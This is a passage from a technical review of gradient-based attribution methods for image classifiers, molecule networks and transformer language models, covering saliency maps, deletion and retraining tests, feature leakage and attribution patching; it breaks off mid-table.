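This is probably a result of the training rule. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to logit k is P_k minus 1 for the correct class and P_k for every other class. These derivatives sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over all classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum. In an ordinary network, the gradient of a class's logit is therefore close to the gradient of that logit minus the average logit. In the lynx example, comparing lynx with the average class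 still gave fur as much weight as ear tufts.

A version of Grad-CAM based on the log-odds differed from the ordinary maps by 0.006 to 0.085. Piland and colleagues treat similarity to Grad-CAM as a strength in a contrastive map, but some difference is desirable if the aim is to explain a close decision.

They also fine-tuned the networks to give misleading Grad-CAM maps and measured how much each kind of map changed. In a ResNet-50, the change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM, 0.080 for the log-odds version and 0.057 for the version that subtracts the mean. In a ConvNeXt, subtracting the mean did not help (0.115 against 0.111). The contrastive maps do not fully resist this manipulation, because fine-tuning changes the probabilities as well as the shared component.

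### Logits as a model of what each class looks like

Since logit gradients could be almost anything, it is puzzling that they often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of its images. They define a density, a function that is high for likely images and low for unlikely ones, over images x and classes c:

p(x, c) = e^(S_c(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total probability equal to one. Dividing p(x, c) by its sum over the classes gives the softmax probability, so this reading fits any softmax classifier. The gradient of a logit then equals ∇log p(x|c), the direction that makes an image more typical of class c according to the model.

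Adding the same function g of the input to every class score multiplies the densities of all classes by e^g. This changes which images are likely under the model but not how it labels them, so training for classification alone need not produce accurate densities. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients look like the object when the model's implicit densities are close to the real distribution of images.

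To test this, they used score matching, a method that fits the gradient of a model's log density to that of the data. In practice it minimises the average, over the training images, of

(sum of the second derivatives of log p with respect to each pixel) + ½·‖∇log p‖²

This favours densities with peaks at real images, where the gradient is small and the curvature is negative. Computing the second derivatives for every image would be too slow, so they estimated the first term from how much the logit rose when they added slight noise to the image.

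They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, including one with the score-matching term, one with a term that pushed the densities away from the data ("anti-score-matching"), and one with a penalty on the size of the gradient. To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient of a class's logit uphill, and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the class in the resulting image.

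| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. They were noisiest with anti-score-matching and looked most like the object with score matching and the gradient penalty. This supports the hypothesis, but density modelling may not be the underlying cause, since the gradient penalty did best without being designed to improve it. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its implicit density model was poor. Srinivas and Fleuret do not establish why ordinary training produces any alignment, but they suggest that gradient descent may itself favour small gradients.

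Another test raises doubts about what the clearer maps explain. Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, replaced these with the image's mean pixel value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Accuracy stayed higher when the pixels were chosen using maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they were chosen using the ordinary network's own map. A map computed from another network's weights cannot show how the ordinary network reached its answer. The other networks' maps probably did better because they located the object, which matters to any competent classifier.

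They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. They also recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than the logit, because on this reading a change in the logit shows how typical the altered image is of its class.

### Directions the data never take

Differentiating the log-odds removes the freedom to add g. But any gradient also depends on how the model responds to inputs that never occur. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows this with forecasts from two successive values of a series. Suppose x2 is always exactly half of x1, and compare two models:

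A = x2

B = x2 + 0.5·(x2 − 0.5·x1)

The bracket in B is zero for all real data, so A and B make the same forecast on that data. But the gradient is (0, 1) for A and (−0.25, 1.5) for B. In the paper's experiment, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two forms of integrated gradients all gave x1 a score of zero in the first model and a nonzero score in the second.

Integrated gradients fails here even with a baseline of (0, 0), where the whole path runs through values the data can take. The attributions have the same total for both models, but the method divides that total using partial derivatives. Each partial derivative describes changing one value while holding the other fixed, which never happens in the data. The derivative along the data, where x2 rises by 0.5 for each unit of x1, is 0.5 for both models.

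The paper argues that x1 should get zero in both models because it adds no information about the forecast once we know x2. But x2 also adds none once we know x1, so the same rule would give both inputs zero. When two inputs always move together, real data cannot show which one a model uses. The gradient does distinguish the models, and it correctly predicts that a sensor fault that changed only x1 would affect B and not A. Whether distinguishing them counts as an error depends on whether the user cares about such inputs.

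### Why adversarially trained models have clearer gradients

The pixels in photographs are related in many such ways. Realistic images form a thin curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Small steps along this surface lead to other plausible images, while steps off it mostly add what looks like noise.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use robustness to off-manifold noise, which moves an image away from the manifold of plausible images, to explain why networks trained on adversarial examples have gradients that look much more like the object. They prove that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold part of the noise causes the same share of the mean squared change in output as the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes to the gradient's squared length. If the gradient's component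 is 3 along the manifold and 1 off it, both shares are 1/10. A model whose output doesn't change with off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that points towards other plausible images.

They narrow this down further by distinguishing the signal from the distractor. In pictures of cats and dogs with varied backgrounds, the animal is the signal, and the background, which may have nothing to do with the label, is the distractor. The best possible classifier ignores the distractor, so its gradient lies along the signal alone. They hypothesise that the same is roughly true of robust networks.

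Adversarial training teaches a network to resist changes in every direction, so it is not obvious why it should mainly reduce off-manifold sensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell real images apart, but can lose sensitivity off the manifold without doing worse on those images.

They tested this by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness, using several training methods, and estimating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The networks went through three stages:

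- With little robustness training, they were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked noisy.
- With more, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. The gradients looked clearest at this stage.
- With too much, sensitivity along the surface fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less clear again.

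To measure clarity, they compared each gradient with ∇log p(x|c) estimated by a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. This is a weak test of the claim about signal and distractor, because ∇log p(x|c) describes everything that makes an image typical, including its background. In a separate and more direct test, they added a meaningless letter "A" to MNIST digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

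Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. They also note that some datasets have no distractor. For example, if the background helps predict the label, even the best classifier's gradient will include it.

### Clearer maps and better explanations

It is easy to produce a clear logit map that explains nothing. The function g(x) = ½·Σ x_i² has the image x itself as its gradient. Adding a large multiple of g to every logit would make the map for every class nearly a copy of the image without changing any prediction.

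Robust training changes what the network responds to, so its clearer map may accurately describe a different model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied how people judge such maps. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs an early layer's activations and adds the result back to them. Adversarial training made the maps change more relative to changes in the logits, and the blurring was meant to correct this.

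Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification. The table also gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its score on a faithfulness test that removes the highest-ranked pixels.

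| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The ratings rose by about half, but faithfulness rose much less, and on Fashion-MNIST it barely changed (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23). The students described the ordinary maps as too noisy and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object, which is a judgement of plausibility. They also said they trusted the two robust networks' classifications more, although these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on both datasets.

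## Experiments that test whether gradients find the features a model uses

The students who rated maps for Bhusal and colleagues could judge which ones looked informative, but not which were correct, because they didn't know which features the network used. Comparing methods doesn't show which maps are correct either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have therefore tested explanations by changing the input and observing how the network responds, or by building data and networks for which they know in advance which features are used.

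### Deleting pixels

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked pixels and checks whether the network's score or accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are replaced. An insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

The altered pictures look unlike anything the network saw in training, and this alone can greatly reduce its accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy happened because the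 altered pictures were unfamiliar to it.

The choice of replacement also matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They deleted patches either by painting them black, white or the scan's minimum intensity, or by attention masking, which removes them from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the curve of the network's confidence as patches are deleted, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradient over positions.

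| Order of deletion | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM did no better than chance when tested with black patches, but well above chance when tested with attention masking. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think this created artefacts that obscured the differences between methods. They prefer attention masking, which requires a transformer.

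The order of the two best methods changed with the replacement, although the differences between them were within the margin of error. The order also depended on which part of the curve was scored. Over the first 30% of deletions, gradient attention rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117 (lower is better), while Grad-CAM did better at insertion (0.637 against 0.621, where higher is better). Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, so most of its lead over random deletion depended on knowing which class to explain. The study covers one network with 57% accuracy and omits the plain input gradient, so it is better evidence about deletion tests than about which map to use.

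### Removing pixels and training again

Removing pixels from an image can lower a network's accuracy because evidence is missing or because the altered image looks unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to separate the two effects. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the mean colour, then measures the accuracy of a new network trained from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. Srinivas and Fleuret used a test of this kind for FullGrad on CIFAR-100. Hooker and colleagues ran theirs on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for every setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random pixels, and SmoothGrad, which averages maps from noisy copies of an image,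 did worse than a single map. Two related methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10, where removing pixels in the order integrated gradients ranked them, highest first, did not lower accuracy until 70% were gone.

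ROAR measures a different network from the one that produced the maps, and that network's accuracy may not drop until every copy of a redundant cue is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points, but argue that if accuracy does drop, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too.

Hooker and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show how the two networks can differ. Four of its 16 features carry a weak signal about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise about ten times as strong. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, following what they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but held until all 12 were gone when the network was retrained, as in ROAR. They conclude that only ROAR exposed the bad ranking.

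But the 12 features are useful to the original model because they measure the disturbance, which a least-squares model can then subtract from the other four. Deleting them therefore harms that model, while a retrained model can learn to cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features. The test without retraining arguably showed which features the model used, while ROAR showed where the data held information.

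### Why blurred maps score well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that some maps also score better on ROAR because of their shape. On photographs of 200 bird species, a network retrained with a random half of the pixels removed was 71% accurate. When a single random rectangle of the same area was removed instead, accuracy was 28%. Neither choice of pixels used any information about a network. The rectangle lowered accuracy more because a large hole is harder to fill in from its surroundings than scattered gaps are.

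They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods and baselines. The blurring did not use the image or the network, so it could not add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce ROAR's problems.

Song and colleagues give an extreme case with two pixels, where the label always equals pixel 1 and pixel 2 is random. If a network relies on pixel 2, an accurate map of it marks pixel 2. Removing pixel 2 leaves pixel 1 intact, so the retrained network predicts the label perfectly and the accurate map gets the worst possible score. A rule that marks pixel 1 for every network gets the best possible score, even though it gives no information about any of them.

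This bias may explain part of the success of smoother maps, but it does not explain the plain gradient's poor results in Hooker and colleagues' tests. The gradient did no better than randomly chosen pixels, which are at least as scattered as a noisy gradient map.

### Comparing the brightest pixels with the darkest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind a saliency map directly. They state it as the claim that features with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than features with smaller ones. Removing only the top pixels cannot test this, so their score, DiffROAR, compares both ends of the ranking:

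DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

Each term in the score requires training a new network on images with all pixels blanked except the ones that term covers. The score is positive if the pixels with the largest gradients are more informative, as assumed, about zero if the ranking is random, and negative if the pixels with the smallest gradients are more informative.

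They computed it for ordinary networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples, using four image datasets. These include SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
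| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | About as good as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |

For one adversarially trained SVHN network, accuracy was about 40 points higher with the top 5% of pixels than with the bottom 5%. For three other architectures, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11, the difference between the top and bottom 20% was about −5, 2 and 1 points respectively after ordinary training, and about 15 points for all three after adversarial training.

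The negative scores are surprising because they mean that a new network learned more from the pixels the map did not highlight than from the ones it did. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the training settings or the value that replaced the missing pixels, and when they differentiated the training loss instead of the logit. Ranking pixels by signed gradients instead of their magnitudes somewhat improved the scores of an ordinary ResNet-18.

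DiffROAR still relies on retrained networks, which Shah and colleagues call its main limitation. The shape of the masks could also affect the results. If the brightest pixels cluster and the darkest ones are spread evenly, a retrained network may do better with the dark ones even if the original network relied on the bright ones.

### Pictures with a meaningless half

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence for the class was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, whatever the class.

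A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both correctly classified 99.99% of test pictures, each of which contained a digit and a square. Blanking the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradient maps highlighted the square as well as the digit after ordinary training, and only the digit after adversarial training.

In a second version, the digit was always on top, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks left the square dark. So the square was bright in the first version only because other pictures had a digit in that position, an effect Shah and colleagues call "feature leakage". They also considered whether the stray gradients might be left over from the random starting weights. This is unlikely, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

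Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation also highlighted the square. So did occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and reruns the network. Occlusion measures actual changes in the score, so the square must affect the score even though it hardly ever changes the decision. The gradient therefore correctly indicated that strokes making the square look more like a digit would change the score. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight, but a user who wants to know what in the picture produced the answer would easily misread the bright square as evidence.

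### How features leak

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simpler setting. In the simplest version, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs has to predict the label.

The proof builds on a theorem by Chizat and Bach about networks whose hidden layer grows without limit. If training by gradient descent converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. For weights of a fixed total size, this is a network that makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible. Shah and colleagues show that two kinds of hidden unit are enough for such a classifier:

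f(x) = a·[ReLU(c·s + c) − ReLU(−c·s + c)], where s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

Here a and c are positive constants. Since s is always +1 or −1, the bracket equals 2c·s, and the network adds up the first five numbers. Wherever the label is, the gradient is equally large for all five and zero for the last five. The gradient therefore shows where a label can occur but not where it occurs in this input.

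Training favours the sum because a unit that adds all five numbers helps with every example, while a unit that uses only one number helps with a fifth of them. Under the same limit on the weights, the summing network reaches a margin of 0.204, compared with at most 0.071 for a network whose units each use one number.

The full theorem replaces the single numbers with blocks of numbers and adds a little noise. It proves that a max-margin classifier with leakage exists, but it doesn't prove that every training run reaches one, and it doesn't cover deep networks. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, the ordinary network did give equal weight to all five positions.

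Gradient times input would find the right position in this example, because the other four numbers are zero. But multiplying by the input cannot remove the leak in BlockMNIST, because the square also has bright pixels.

An adversarially trained network cannot rely on the sum, because an attacker who can change every number by 0.35 can change the sum of five by 1.75, enough to reverse the answer. In the experiment, the gradient of such a network pointed only to the position that held the label. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the network's units each look at one position and have a negative bias, which keeps them off unless that position clearly holds something. They could not prove that training leads to this solution.

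### Planted shortcuts and triggers

Other experiments plant a misleading cue and check whether attribution maps reveal it or help people find it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave people attribution maps and asked them to judge models, some of them defective. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, the participants failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

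*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by some of the same researchers, studies models trained to depend on a planted signal. Explanations helped little if the user did not already know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution maps could also highlight a signal that the model did not use. The watermark on the cat pictures is an easier case, because a developer who sees a bright corner on the map can recognise the watermark there.

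Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods using trojans, which are planted rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the picture. They measured the average pixel-by-pixel difference between each method's maps and masks of the triggers. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only an occlusion method from 2013 consistently beat a blank map.

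This measure penalizes noisy maps heavily. If a trigger covers a small part of the picture, a blank map is correct almost everywhere, and every stray bright pixel counts against a method even if the trigger is the brightest area. But a blank map is also easy to beat, since a map with one bright pixel on the trigger and none elsewhere would score better.

### Inputs that cannot affect the output

A trojan trigger has a known effect, but the rest of the picture may also influence the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), ensured that most of the picture could not influence the score being explained. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of a VGG-11 or a ResNet-18, and gave each its own classification layer. The score for the top left photograph could not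 depend on the other three, so any attribution to them was wrong. The bottom right photograph showed the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class.

Plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation located the correct photograph almost perfectly. This result was almost guaranteed, since the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it gives each filter one weight for the whole grid, so a filter that matters in the top left also highlights the bottom right.

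The ranking changed when the network processed the whole grid at once, as it would an ordinary picture. Gradient-based maps of the input pixels became so noisy that positive scores were nearly as likely outside the right photograph as inside it, while Grad-CAM did well. Rao and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, which is easier. When they applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the same late layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM.

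Blurring the pixel maps also helped. On the VGG-11, integrated gradients with a wide blur located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM. On the ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspect that the cause is batch normalisation, which shifts activations and so scrambles the signs of individual contributions. A VGG-11 with batch normalisation behaved like the ResNet-18. Unlike a ROAR score, the share of the map that falls on the right photograph does not automatically improve when the map is smoother. In the connected grid, however, attribution outside the right photograph may be correct, because one dog's features can raise the model's score for another breed.

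### Networks with hand-set rules

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set every weight by hand in 14 networks, each of which detects one molecular motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. Each layer passes information between neighbouring atoms, so later units can respond to larger pieces of the motif. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. A good explanation should rank the motif's atoms above all others. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random atom in the motif above a random atom outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

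Each network comes in two versions that give the same yes-or-no answers. One outputs the strength of the best match in the molecule. The other caps that strength at 1, so with a single match it in effect computes 1 − ReLU(1 − match).

| Method | Uncapped output | Capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

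The cap saturates the output, so the gradient is zero for every atom and can't be used to rank them, even though the motif and the decisions haven't changed. The uncapped version causes a different error when a molecule contains the motif twice, because taking the maximum sends the gradient to only one copy.

Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 capped networks. The worst case was a motif with a nitrogen atom bonded to three carbons, where it was perfect for 964 of 1,137 molecules. The network for this motif has separate units for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. In a molecule where the nitrogen has a fourth carbon outside the motif, the units for four neighbours do the work. With all inputs scaled by α along the path from the baseline, the relevant unit outputs

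ReLU(4·α³ − 3)

The unit for four neighbours switches on at α ≈ 0.91, after which the fourth carbon counts as much as the other three, so integrated gradients assigns it credit. Deleting that carbon would not change the answer, because the units for three neighbours would take over. Matuszek and colleagues count the credit as an error. It is one if the explanation should describe the rule, but less clearly so if it should describe the units that carried out the rule in this molecule.

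They then built a network to make integrated gradients fail. They chose a small motif for which integrated gradients had been perfect on all 9,999 molecules, and added unnecessary layers to the network that pass the signal through neighbouring atoms. The predictions on real molecules stayed the same, but integrated gradients was now perfect for only 7.6% of them. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks give the same outputs for real molecules but different outputs for the scaled-down ones along the path.

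Another hand-built network uses a more common type of layer and detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. On this network, the plain gradient scored 0.79 and integrated gradients 0.71. The network represents oxygen by zeros, the same values as the baseline, so integrated gradients assigns oxygen an attribution of zero. The plain gradient highlights oxygen only because of derivatives for other elements the atom could have been, and Matuszek and colleagues call this success accidental.

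They warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods, and say that it cannot show how often these failures occur in trained networks. But when a map looks wrong in WOMBAT, the map must be at fault, whereas with a trained network the fault could lie in either the map or the network.

### Where gradients did well

Plain gradients passed several of these tests. They did not highlight the disconnected photographs, the square in BlockMNIST when the digit was always on top, or most atoms outside the motif when the output had no cap. They also ranked pixels usefully in the SVHN network and in all the adversarially trained networks. Outside these experiments, they recovered the substructures that cause mutations in Baehrens and colleagues' study, and beat integrated gradients on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular tasks.

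In these cases, the output was sensitive to the same features the network used. This requires that the output has not levelled off, as the two versions of the WOMBAT networks show, and that the score responds little or not at all to irrelevant inputs. Cutting the connections guarantees the second condition, and adversarial training seems to achieve it to some extent.

Gradients also do better when a feature means the same thing in every example. A column in a table or a count of a molecular substructure always represents the same quantity, but a given pixel may show a dog in one photograph and grass in the next. The two versions of BlockMNIST differ only in this respect. A fixed position is not enough, however. The clothes in Fashion-MNIST are always centred, and the gradients of the ordinary network still did about as well as a random ranking.

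## Gradient estimates of what matters inside language models

Researchers can check a gradient estimate inside a language model against a direct measurement. They replace one internal activation, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes. A large model has too many activations to test each one this way, so researchers use gradients to predict the results. Saturation and redundancy cause errors in these predictions too, mostly in the part of the model that moves information between words.

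### Attention scores, weights and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every possible next token. It keeps a vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds to these vectors. MLP layers are small networks that work on one position at a time, while attention layers copy information from one position to another.

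An attention layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head does the following:

1. It multiplies that position's query with the key of each position j up to that point. The result, usually divided by a constant, is the attention score a_j.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights s_j.
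3. The head multiplies each position's value v_j by its weight and adds up the results, Σ s_j·v_j.

Researchers' usual test case is indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue a text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". An attention head that helps to produce "Mary" might give the position of "Mary" a weight close to 1 and copy the value from that position to the end of the text.

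### Activation patching and its estimate

Activation patching uses two prompts with different answers, such as the sentence above and a copy with the names exchanged. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations, then runs the original prompt again, replaces one activation with its value from the other prompt, and recomputes everything that follows. The researcher usually measures the effect as the change in the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If replacing a head's output lowers the difference from 3 to 1, the head's effect is −2.

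Every measurement takes a separate run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching replaces the measurement with a first-order estimate. If M is the logit difference, a the activation on the original prompt and a′ its value on the other prompt, then

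effect ≈ (a′ − a)·∂M/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations at once. Apart from its sign, the formula is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, applied to activations instead of pixels.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide which activations to patch first. Researchers rank the activations by the size of their estimates, then actually patch them, starting at the top. This reveals any estimate that was too large. But an activation whose estimate is wrongly close to zero ranks too low to be checked, so Kramár and colleagues concentrate on these false negatives.

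### Saturated attention, redundant attention and cancellation

If a patch changes only one key, the attention weight on that position is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose the weight on "Mary" is sigmoid(6), or 0.998. The slope there is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts that lowering the score by 12 will change the weight by −0.030. The weight actually falls to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The slope is just as small for a weight near 0, so the estimate can also miss a patch that would draw a head's attention to a new position. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot.

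Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a different problem, which they call attention self-repair. Let g_j be the derivative of the output with respect to the weight s_j. The derivative with respect to the score a_j is then

∂M/∂a_j = s_j·Σ_k s_k·(g_j − g_k)

The g's appear in the derivative only as differences, because softmax can raise one weight only by lowering others. If every position with a sizeable weight carries the same information, these differences are zero and so is the derivative.

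An attention head might have three positions with scores 5, 5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the head outputs 0.997. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the output by only 0.003, because its weight passes to the other position with value 1. Lowering both reduces the output by 0.33. The two positions are redundant evidence, like x1 and x2 in min(1, x1 + x2), but here softmax creates the redundancy. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

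Activation patching would also show almost no effect from changing one score. The near-zero derivative therefore misleads only a user who wants to know whether the head's choice of positions matters at all. But in the saturated example, the gradient estimate differs greatly from what activation patching would measure.

Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives due to cancellation. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

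### Repairs to the gradient

AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, computes the softmax step exactly. For each replaced query or key, it calculates the new attention weights and multiplies their change by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the saturated example, it would use the true change of −0.995 and estimate only the weight's effect on the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

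To reduce cancellation, AtP\* also repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. For attention in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. AtP\* does not reveal redundant positions, because in the example above even an exact calculation for one score gives a change of only 0.003.

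*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. In the backward pass, the method holds constant the attention weights, each normalisation layer's divisor, and the ratio of each MLP neuron's output to its input. It also halves the gradient where the network multiplies two branches together. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

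They compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompts of the name task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and for the vectors that the layers add to. But when attention weights are held constant, no signal passes back to queries and keys. Edin and colleagues object that this can discard crucial information. In the saturated example, the key for "Mary" would get a score of zero.

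Edin and colleagues' own method, GIM, keeps the signal through the attention weights but computes the slope of softmax at a higher temperature. This means dividing all the scores by 2 first, which makes the weights more even. The forward pass doesn't change. In the example with scores 5, 5 and 0, the estimates are:

| Change | Actual fall in output | Ordinary gradient | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
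| One high score lowered to 0 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.047 |
| Both high scores lowered to 0 | 0.33 | 0.017 | 0.095 |

The higher temperature moves the estimate toward the joint effect and away from the effect of a single change. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question. They assume that a change early in the model affects all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive.

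GIM also holds the normalising factors constant. It divides the gradient by 2 where two quantities are multiplied, such as a query and a key, because a change in their shared input would otherwise count twice, once through each quantity.

Constant normalisation and the division by 2 may matter more than the higher temperature, which is the change for self-repair. In a test of how well GIM found the words that Gemma-2 2B relied on to answer yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without the higher temperature, 0.37 without constant normalisation, and 0.09 without the division by 2.

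### Scores on a shared benchmark

Researchers often want to find a circuit, the small set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output between two prompts by the gradient at the receiving component. A version with integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path between the two prompts.

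The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such rankings by keeping only the highest-ranked connections and giving all others their values from the other prompt. It measures how much of the model's logit difference remains, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A circuit that always matched the full model would score about 1. Edin and colleagues report these averages over four models and several tasks:

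| Method | Score |
|---|---|
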